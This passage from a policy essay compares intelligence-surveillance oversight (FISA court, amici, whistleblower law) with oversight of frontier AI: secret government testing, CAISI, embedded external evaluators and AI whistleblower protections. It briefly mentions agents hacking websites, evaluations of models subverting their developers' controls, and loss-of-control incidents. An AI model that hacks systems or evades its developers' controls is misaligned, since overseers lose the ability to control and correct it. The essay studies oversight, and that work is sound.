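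The NSA has the technical staff that Rockefeller and the FISA court lacked, but a member of Congress checking the NSA's testing could face the same problem Rockefeller did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds these centers, and developers do not. The proposal would therefore protect better against deference to companies than against deference to the NSA.

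The NSA may also want the models for its own work. Semafor argued that the real purpose of the process is to give the government a head start, which could help with both cyberattacks and defense. An agency that benefits from early access has a reason not to antagonize the companies that provide it.

### A framework only the companies can read

The administration finished the framework by August 1. A White House official confirmed this in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* but gave no details. Only the participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see it, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*.

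Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) recounts that a nonprofit requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. The nonprofit later narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms for companies joining a related cybersecurity clearinghouse, the identities of the trusted partners and the legal authority for both programs. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the records, which came to 60 pages according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). It did so despite an agreement between the two sides in September, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported.

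One of the records is a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government withheld it, citing exemptions for classified material, information that other laws keep confidential, and internal deliberations. If this is the final framework, the exemption for deliberations is a poor fit, because it mainly protects advice given before a decision. But the government needs only one valid exemption, and courts tend to defer to its classification decisions.

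The government also withheld a May draft of an executive order on AI security. The government says the draft includes discussion of legal authority with the Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch. Withholding that discussion resembles keeping the interpretation of "relevant" secret in the phone records program. However, the government used that interpretation to compel phone companies, while the AI framework is officially voluntary.

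### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The administration's treatment of two models in June casts doubt on whether the process is voluntary in practice. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable 5, the version that Anthropic had just released to the public. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, and the Brennan Center called this a "chaotic" ban on foreign users, but the wider public lost access too. The shutdown lasted 19 days (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

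Technical findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but attributed the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. The company said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

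The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing. The center is a liberal think tank, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion, so partisanship alone does not explain the criticism. The foundation's article adds that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get approval.

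OpenAI gave up a planned launch at the government's request two weeks after Anthropic had lost access to its market. OpenAI may have complied because it feared the same treatment, but this is inferred from the timing. For the largest developers, the voluntary process probably works much like a permit with unpublished conditions.

The Center for American Progress accepts that restricting Mythos may have been justified, but worries that an administration could secretly favor its allies, for example by giving only one political party early access to a model. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but such favoritism would be hard to detect while the list of partners is secret.

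### CAISI stops publishing

Days after Trump signed the order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order. This account comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report that the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued its internal testing. The same sources said the White House had also made CAISI remove an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company.

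The halt was supposed to last while agencies carried out the order, but CAISI was still not publishing in November, three months after officials finished the framework. By then it had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent director. The White House had forced out one director in April after a few days, and his successor resigned after about three months. Two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

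Some observers think closer ties to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics fear that officials could suppress or change its findings to suit the technology industry. The Associated Press story gives no example of a changed finding, but outside researchers have lost a source of published government test results that they could examine and challenge.

### The Super Intelligence Force

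On October 4 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The group has 120 days to report to Trump on matters including civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the risks of excessive regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter also raises the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to report security breaches. Such a requirement would go beyond the voluntary White House accord that leading developers signed in September.

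Clayton's appointment gives an intelligence official a central role in AI policy, but the task force is not an intelligence agency. One of its vice chairs heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. Clayton said developers were responsible when their agents hacked into websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

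There are reasons to doubt that the force will open the testing process to the public. Clayton's office shared responsibility for the missed deadline to release the FISA court's ruling on search filters. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that a council led by the venture capitalist David Sacks will conduct the force's study of AI risks. Sacks had warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models. He may be right, but the study will be more credible if the council publishes its evidence and any dissents.

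### How much needs to stay secret

Some secrecy about testing is easy to justify. If developers knew the exact test questions, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. Attackers could use detailed results to learn which systems a model can break into. The science of testing is also immature; Semafor compared today's models to the airplanes of the 1920s and suggested that the government does not yet have a reliable safety test to hide. If officials published a fixed threshold now, they might commit themselves to a poor measure.

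These arguments justify keeping test questions and technical results secret, but not the whole process. An immature test needs more outside criticism because its designers are more likely to have made mistakes. De Mooy accepts that the government should review powerful models before release. She points out that the government long published the encryption strengths that triggered export controls while keeping its assessment methods classified.

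A comparable AI threshold would be cruder. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations of training computation, and a proposed federal law sets one ten times higher, but a developer can make a model more capable through further training that adds little to the total. De Mooy therefore wants any such number to serve only as an initial screen, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities.

She also calls for:

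- a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power;
- public criteria for choosing trusted partners, of which there were about 100;
- written reasons for each decision and an appeal to another government authority;
- yearly public figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

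The Center for American Progress goes further and wants court review of any restriction on a model. On paper, the rules for Section 702 surveillance already meet several of these demands:

| Question | Section 702 | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| What is the standard? | A public law and partly published procedures | A classified threshold |
| Is there a time limit? | Each approval lasts up to a year | Access lasts up to 30 days, with no rule for what follows |
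| Must officials explain decisions? | The court gives written reasons, and officials review significant opinions for release | No requirement |
| Who can appeal? | The government and the companies that must hand over data | The order creates no enforceable rights |
| What figures must the public get? | Yearly counts of targets and searches | No requirement |

The missed deadline for the 2026 FISA ruling shows that officials can ignore disclosure requirements. But if the government can publish an estimate of how many foreigners it targets without naming them, it can probably publish how many models it has tested. Detailed test results are harder to anonymize, because there are so few frontier developers that readers could guess which model a result describes.

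De Mooy's most debatable demand is that a model be released automatically once the testing deadline passes. This would prevent officials from delaying a model indefinitely, but testers might not find a serious danger in time. Her exception addresses this by letting the government stop a release under a specific legal power, though it would have to state its reasons. The suspension of Fable 5 shows that the government can act quickly when it wants to.

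### UK AISI's access and independence

UK AISI also lacks regulatory powers and needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, but it can still publish some of its results. Transformer reported that the safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Developers write those reports, and CAISI may pass on its findings privately, so the difference does not prove that the British testers are better.

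UK AISI also has far more resources than CAISI. Transformer put its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while the Associated Press put CAISI's $10 million budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. Neither comparison shows how much of either budget goes to testing models before release.

Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* noted that in autumn 2025 UK AISI hired Adam Beaumont, former AI chief at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, as interim director. His background could make the institute more secretive or persuade developers to trust it with more sensitive material. It is not evidence that the institute would go easy on AI companies, since the institute examines those companies and not GCHQ.

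American policy may be a greater threat to UK AISI's early access to American models. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, UK AISI could lose that access even if the developers wanted to continue the testing.

### Evidence that would show capture

To find out whether AI companies had captured either body, an investigator could compare drafts with final reports and look for findings that disappeared after a developer commented. The investigator could also check whether a tester examined a company's next model less thoroughly after the company threatened to withdraw access.

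CAISI and UK AISI have agreed to share research and testing, so an investigator could also compare their results for the same models. If CAISI repeatedly missed vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, its smaller staff might be the reason. It would be more suspicious if CAISI missed them only in one developer's models.

So far, outsiders know only of risk factors at UK AISI, chiefly its need for developers' consent. The American record contains stronger evidence of political control. The White House removed a CAISI director and stopped the center's public reports, and the center's tests apparently had little influence on the Fable 5 decision. OpenAI, by contrast, urged the administration to give CAISI more resources, perhaps because it wants a competent tester or prefers one it already knows.

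The best test of favoritism would be to compare the government's results for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. If the models had similar cyber capabilities, officials would need to explain why Anthropic had to take its model offline while OpenAI could offer its own to selected partners. The government has not published its results for either model.

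## Outside challengers bound by confidentiality

A government tester can report that a model is dangerous, but isn't responsible for arguing against its release. For most of its history, the FISA court had nobody to argue against the government either. In 2015 Congress gave it a small panel of outside lawyers with security clearances. AI companies have since begun to admit outside researchers under similar secrecy, most notably in four agreements that OpenAI announced in November 2026.

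### Why the court heard only the government

Congress modeled the FISA court's process on the one for ordinary search warrants. Police apply to a judge without telling the suspect, who can usually challenge the search later if the case goes to trial. People under FISA surveillance seldom get that chance because they rarely find out they were watched.

In 1978 Griffin Bell, President Jimmy Carter's attorney general, told a Senate subcommittee that he didn't see how the court could hear an opposing side. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (2021) lists Bell's three reasons: the executive branch had its own safeguards, surveillance orders were often urgent, and officials would tell the judges less if an outsider who might leak the information was listening.

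In 2002 the government appealed a FISA court ruling for the first time, and twelve of its senior lawyers appeared before three appeals judges in a secure room at the Justice Department. The judges had accepted two written briefs from outsiders who had heard about the appeal, but they let nobody argue against the government in person. The arrangement struck the judges as odd, and one remarked that a reader of the transcript might think the FISA court was the opposing party.

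The comparison with warrants became weaker once the court began approving whole programs. Besides narrow questions of fact, such as whether one suspect was probably a spy, the court now had to decide whether "relevant" could cover nearly every American's phone records. That legal question affected millions of people, and the government had no opponent to challenge its reasoning. Companies could contest the orders they received, but when Chin wrote, Yahoo was the only one publicly known to have done so, and it lost.

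### How the amici work

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama said an adversary should challenge the government's position in appropriate cases. Some lawmakers proposed a permanent special advocate to represent privacy and civil liberties before the court. Others wanted a list of lawyers whom judges could call on when they chose. Some judges intervened in the debate, and critics raised constitutional objections to an advocate. Congress chose the list, the weaker option, in the USA FREEDOM Act.

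Under that law, the presiding judges of the FISA court and its appeals court choose at least five people to serve as amici. A judge must appoint one when, in the court's opinion, a case presents "a novel or significant interpretation of the law", unless the judge finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. Judges may also appoint an amicus in any other case, including for technical advice.

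An amicus can read the government's application and any other material the court considers relevant, but cannot appeal. The judge who made the decision chooses whether to refer a legal question to the appeals court.

This gives the judge a great deal of control over the challenger. A judge who misunderstands a program may not realize that it raises a new legal question, so the NSA's false description of the alert list would probably not have prompted an appointment. The Carter Page applications fell outside the system because lawmakers did not intend amici for routine applications that depend on facts, and the problem there was that the FBI had left facts out.

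### The evidence on their influence

Chin contacted all seven lawyers who had served on the panel, and six agreed to anonymous interviews. He also interviewed two former judges of the FISA courts and three former senior government lawyers, and studied declassified documents. He concluded that the amici had not substantially interfered with the timely collection of intelligence, but that the available record suggested they had done little for privacy and civil liberties.

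The first finding weakens Bell's argument about urgency, at least for the few cases in which amici took part, but it cannot show how a permanent opponent in thousands of cases would affect the court's speed.

The second finding is harder to establish. The people Chin interviewed were partly judging their own influence, and the opinions the government releases may not be typical. An amicus could also have an effect that doesn't appear in any opinion, for example if the government drops a weak argument before a hearing. Amici did make a difference in at least one important case, when they urged Judge Boasberg to require written reasons for searches, which the FBI introduced after his 2018 ruling.

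Chin proposes a permanent office of the special advocate, which would oppose the government at the court and audit applications the court had already approved. The audits respond to the Page case. A later inspector general's review covered about 7,000 applications approved between January 2015 and March 2020 and found that the files meant to support the FBI's factual claims were wholly or partly missing for 183. A part-time lawyer appointed to a single case could hardly have noticed that pattern. The inspector general found it without an advocate, so Chin's audits would mainly help by letting the office take its findings straight to a judge.

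Opponents might reply, as Bell did, that officials will disclose less in front of an adversary. Nobody can test this directly, but the government repeatedly gave the court false or incomplete accounts when no adversary was present. Laurence Silberman, one of the three judges at the 2002 hearing, raised a more basic objection with Chin. He had opposed FISA in 1978 because he thought judges should not make decisions that mix law with foreign policy, and he feared the executive branch would take less responsibility for checking itself if they did. A special advocate would not address that objection.

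### The 2024 law

The 2024 reform requires amici to take part in the yearly Section 702 reviews, so an outsider now sees these cases even if the judge does not recognize a new legal question. But Goitein objects that the law also limited the issues amici may address.

Limiting amici to the questions a judge has identified could undo much of the benefit of having them, because they could help the judge answer those questions better but could not raise problems the judge had missed. Amici presumably took part in the March 2026 case about search filters, but while the opinion remains secret, outsiders cannot tell whether an amicus, the judge or the Justice Department raised the objection.

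### Promises of employee-level access

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to pace the development of frontier AI. As a first step, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Sam Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same.

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, welcomed the pledges but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings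 had little influence on the companies' decisions.

OpenAI announced its agreements on November 16. Two of the assessors, METR and Apollo, had worked with the company before. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire studies how models process information internally. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, parts of which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length. Some details of Apollo's access come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. A dash in the table marks a missing detail.

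| | Apollo | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Duration | Four months, six people | — | Six weeks from early December | — |
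| Access | Relevant code, data, training records and unfinished versions, for agreed models and periods | Samples of versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| Publication | Two reports | — | One report, with no results on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
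| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | — | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other nonpublic information | — |
| Quoting employees | Only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently | — | — | — |

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches and the developer's system rewards the successful ones. OpenAI's general protocols also have a section on employee discussions and attestation, so the rule Apollo describes may apply to the others.

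These terms are better for the public than OpenAI's earlier ones. Under the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the terms themselves were confidential, and assessors needed the company's written approval before publishing anything. In a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo and Transluce may now explain publicly how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also report which requests for more access OpenAI refused.

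The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling, because outsiders have almost no other evidence about those models. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone above OpenAI's management will see them. The public and state regulators will have to rely on that committee to act.

The rule about employees could also hide a lot. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety check. If OpenAI declines to attest to this and Apollo finds no record of it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers would know that something was missing, but they wouldn't know what the engineer had said.

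### OpenAI's reasons and the critics' reply

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Its staff point out that the assessors will see some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

AI companies also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals, CNA reported, citing Reuters. An evaluator may study competing companies. METR, for example, published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research less than two weeks before OpenAI's announcement. An employee who works for one company does not pose quite the same risk. OpenAI's protocols address the risk from evaluators partly through conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods.

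Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak with. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to more people.

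Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI also approves members of some research teams and sets different terms for each organization. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the assessors' announcements support much of the article's description. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also saw the program as a retreat from Altman's promise.

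So far, the critics are right that OpenAI has not kept that promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed. The program is a pilot. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up with broader access in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

OpenAI's security concerns are a good reason to screen the assessors, make them use company devices and check their reports for trade secrets. They are a weaker reason to supervise the assessors' first contact with an employee, because the assessors have already agreed to confidentiality and the employee may know about a problem that nobody thought to include in the scope.

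Technology can ease some of the conflict. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Google and AVERI first approved the code that would run the test. Encrypted questions and the model's weights then went into a protected area of Google's computers, so Google could not read the questions and AVERI could not copy the weights. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. This method works well when an assessor knows which questions to ask a model, but it cannot replace a conversation with the engineer who trained it.

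Anthropic seems to have been slower to publish such arrangements. 24-ore's *OpenAI vendos gjashtë vlerësues të Apollo Research brenda kompanisë*, an Albanian article that relays TechCrunch's reporting, said that the idea came from Anthropic but that OpenAI appeared to be the first to act on it. METR's November report shows that outsiders examine sensitive questions about Anthropic, but it does not establish that Anthropic has given anyone the employee-level access it pledged.

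### Who pays, and what audit laws change

Any payment to a FISA amicus comes from the court, so the NSA cannot use it to reward leniency. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, in money or computing credits, and says payment never depends on the result. That removes the most direct incentive to report favorable results, but assessors may still be lenient in the hope of getting more work.

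Some assessors decline payment. METR took none for the Hugging Face investigation, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but assessors still need the company's consent to return.

Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's researchers are the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a recent takeover target is an awkward choice for an independent check.

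Audit laws would change who decides whether an outsider gets in. Illinois, with SB 315, and California are moving toward checks that a developer could not decline or end after six weeks. California's agencies proposed independent testing and verification in November. An audit would also be a good way to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mowshowitz points out that none of the company's four assessors will address that question.

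If developers can choose among auditing firms, a firm known for harsh reports may lose clients. A state could avoid this by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from fees it charges developers.

### Assessors and adversaries

An assessor answers an agreed question as accurately as possible, and an honest answer may favor the company. An adversary's job is to make the best case against the company, which can include arguing that everyone has been asking the wrong question.

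The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows how an assessor differs from an adversary. An assessor could have tested whether the model had long-range autonomy. An adversary would have argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment whether or not it did, so OpenAI could have lost that argument even after passing the assessor's test.

No major AI regime yet appoints a cleared outsider to argue the case against a developer. California and New York collect reports from developers but appoint nobody to contest them. The EU AI Act comes closest. Its scientific panel can prompt an investigation by alerting regulators when it suspects that a model poses a serious risk, but it does not argue the case itself.

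Ordinary lawsuits do provide adversaries. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. His office can demand evidence and appeal if it loses. But a lawsuit usually starts after something has gone wrong, and a regulator reviewing an unreleased model needs to hear objections earlier.

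### What a cleared challenger would need

The amici's experience suggests that the challenger should automatically receive notice of every case. In California, that would mean seeing each quarterly summary, incident report and revised safety framework when the state does. The challenger should also see any decision by the state that an incident falls below the legal threshold, because such a decision ends the case before anyone has argued it.

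The challenger would then need the power to request records the developer had not selected. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In a regulatory review, the developer should have to justify a refusal to the regulator. The challenger should also be free to speak to employees without telling their managers.

A lawyer with full access to the records would still need engineers and computing power. When OpenAI released an openly available model in 2025, it wanted to know how dangerous the model could become if someone deliberately retrained it for harm. Few outside groups had the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to check its methods and results instead. It changed the final procedure in response to their comments. A challenger could do the same kind of review, but when the answer depends on a disputed experiment, the regulator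 should be able to make the developer rerun it with the challenger's settings.

Funding should last long enough that no unhappy developer or official can end it after one difficult case. A fixed term for the head of the office and a budget drawn from fees on all large developers would help. The office would cost more than a panel of part-time lawyers, and it would sometimes make weak objections because its job is to object. The regulator could reject those if it gave reasons.

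The right of appeal is the hardest part to transfer to AI oversight. Chin's advocate would oppose the government before a court that approves or rejects the government's requests. California and New York do not approve models before release, so there is often no decision to appeal. A challenger there could still contest a finding that an incident was not reportable or that a developer had complied with its framework, if the law let a judge hear the case in secret. A challenger could contest a release before it happened only if the state first gave someone the power to stop it.

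## Whistleblower channels

A challenger with the right to demand records must still know which ones to request. Employees often know, but when their work is secret, telling an outsider may break the law or a contract. In 1998 Congress gave intelligence employees a lawful way to bring complaints involving classified information to its committees. AI employees got their first comparable laws only recently, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 exposed some of the gaps in those laws.

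### The 1998 route to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act lets intelligence employees report an "urgent concern" to Congress, and the U.S. Code (2021) extends the same route to contractors. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a violation of law or a deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information. It can also be a lie to Congress about such an activity, or a reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern. Disagreements about public policy do not count.

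The complaint goes through three steps:

1. The employee takes it to an inspector general, who has 14 calendar days to decide whether it appears credible, according to ODNI's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*.
2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency.
3. The agency head has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees, with any comments.

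A credible complaint should reach Congress within three weeks. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may still approach the congressional intelligence committees, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions for handling classified information. The employee cannot ask a court to review either official's decision.

The agency head's role was a compromise. The Clinton administration had argued that if employees could take secrets straight to Congress, the president would lose control of classified information. But the compromise gives a role in the process to someone the complaint may embarrass or accuse.

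### Thomas Drake

After the September 11 attacks, Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, objected to warrantless surveillance and to Trailblazer, an expensive program for analyzing intercepted communications. He raised his concerns with his superiors, the NSA's inspector general, and congressional investigators. In 2002 several of his former colleagues complained about Trailblazer to the Defense Department's inspector general, and Drake became a main source for the resulting audit. The auditors finished their report in December 2004 and supported much of the criticism, but the public saw only a heavily redacted version, released in 2011.

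Drake also began talking to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act for keeping classified documents. They dropped all ten charges the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for exceeding his authorized use of a government computer.

Using internal channels may have put Drake at greater risk, but his case does not prove that the government prosecuted him for using them. The charges concerned documents, and he had also gone to the press. His lawyers said some of the documents related to the inspector general's audit. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that his colleagues had helped investigators identify Drake. Whether or not Crane is right, anyone who gives an inspector general evidence needs to know in advance which documents they may keep and who will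 learn their name.

### The Ukraine complaint

On August 12, 2019, an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, found the complaint credible and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on August 26. Maguire then had until September 2 to forward it to Congress.

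The acting director of national intelligence asked the Justice Department for advice instead of forwarding the complaint to Congress. The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that a president's call with a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so the complaint did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern" and the seven-day deadline for forwarding it did not apply. The director's office took the same position in its *Sept 13 Letter*. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, disagreed. According to the Justice Department's summary, he thought Trump's request could amount to soliciting an illegal foreign campaign contribution.

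The Justice Department's reading had some basis in the statute's text, which requires a connection to an intelligence activity. But that reading let officials who answered to the president decide whether Congress would see a complaint about him. About 70 inspectors general later objected that the department's opinion would discourage future complaints.

The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson disclosed that it existed. On September 9, he told the House Intelligence Committee that he had received a credible complaint and sent it to Maguire (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). He did not reveal what it said, but lawmakers now knew what to demand, and the dispute soon became public. The administration gave them the complaint on September 25, 23 days late. Trump fired Atkinson the following April.

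A more recent complaint took much longer to reach Congress. In May 2025 an intelligence employee accused Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, of wrongdoing, but congressional leaders did not receive the complaint until February 2026. Because the inspector general's office had not found the allegations against her credible, the employee needed instructions from Gabbard herself before going to Congress. Gabbard denied wrongdoing and denied blocking the complaint. Even if both denials are true, a law should not make a complaint wait for instructions from the person it accuses.

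### Protection against reprisal

Despite its name, the 1998 Act did not originally prohibit reprisals. President Obama banned them in a 2012 directive. Congress wrote protections for intelligence employees into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018, five years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked classified documents.

Contractors remain in a weaker position because an agency can end a contract or ask a firm to move someone off it, and the worker may never find out why. Intelligence employees and contractors must seek a remedy mostly within the executive branch. A panel of inspectors general can review a claim of reprisal and recommend a remedy, but the agency head makes the final decision.

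Security clearances give an agency another way to punish a whistleblower. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Later laws banned agencies from revoking clearances in reprisal, but an agency can still say it revoked a clearance because it no longer trusted the employee, which is hard to disprove. Someone who loses a clearance is also shut out of most other intelligence jobs.

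### OpenAI's exit agreements

AI employees do not need a clearance for most of their work, but contracts can silence them too. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, left the company and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. By refusing, he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

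In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They complained that confidentiality agreements were too broad and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws mainly protect people who report crimes or other violations. A company can take a serious risk with a new model without breaking any law. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 has a similar gap. It excludes policy disagreements, which can include objections to a dangerous but legal decision.

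### Three new kinds of protection

California's SB 53 has protected some AI employees since January 2026. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting tool that accepts anonymous reports. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would add federal protection.

| | SB 53 | EU reporting tool | Proposed federal act |
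|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a work connection to a model provider | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Suspected violations of the AI Act | Security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or failure to respond to a substantial danger |
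| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company | The AI Office | Congress, federal authorities or a supervisor |
| Protection | Lawsuits, with a heavy burden of proof on the employer | National laws against retaliation, which have covered AI Act reports since August 2026 | A Labor Department complaint, then federal court; reinstatement and double back pay |

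SB 53 covers the fewest people. An engineer who works on training and notices falsified safety results may not qualify if risk management is not part of the job. California's general whistleblower law may still help if the falsification is illegal. SB 53 also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter. They must not share a report with any director accused in it.

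The EU tool lets employees report to a government body that their company does not control. EU countries enforce whistleblower protections through their own laws, so it is less clear how much those protections would help someone who works in San Francisco.

The federal bill would reach more people and cover more kinds of danger. It would also bar companies from using contracts to make employees waive their rights, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley tried to pass the bill in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports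 that Democrats will then control both chambers and that lawmakers are already reworking other AI bills.

### The October 2026 dismissals

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation. All three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new model designs that could make a model's reasoning harder for humans to monitor.

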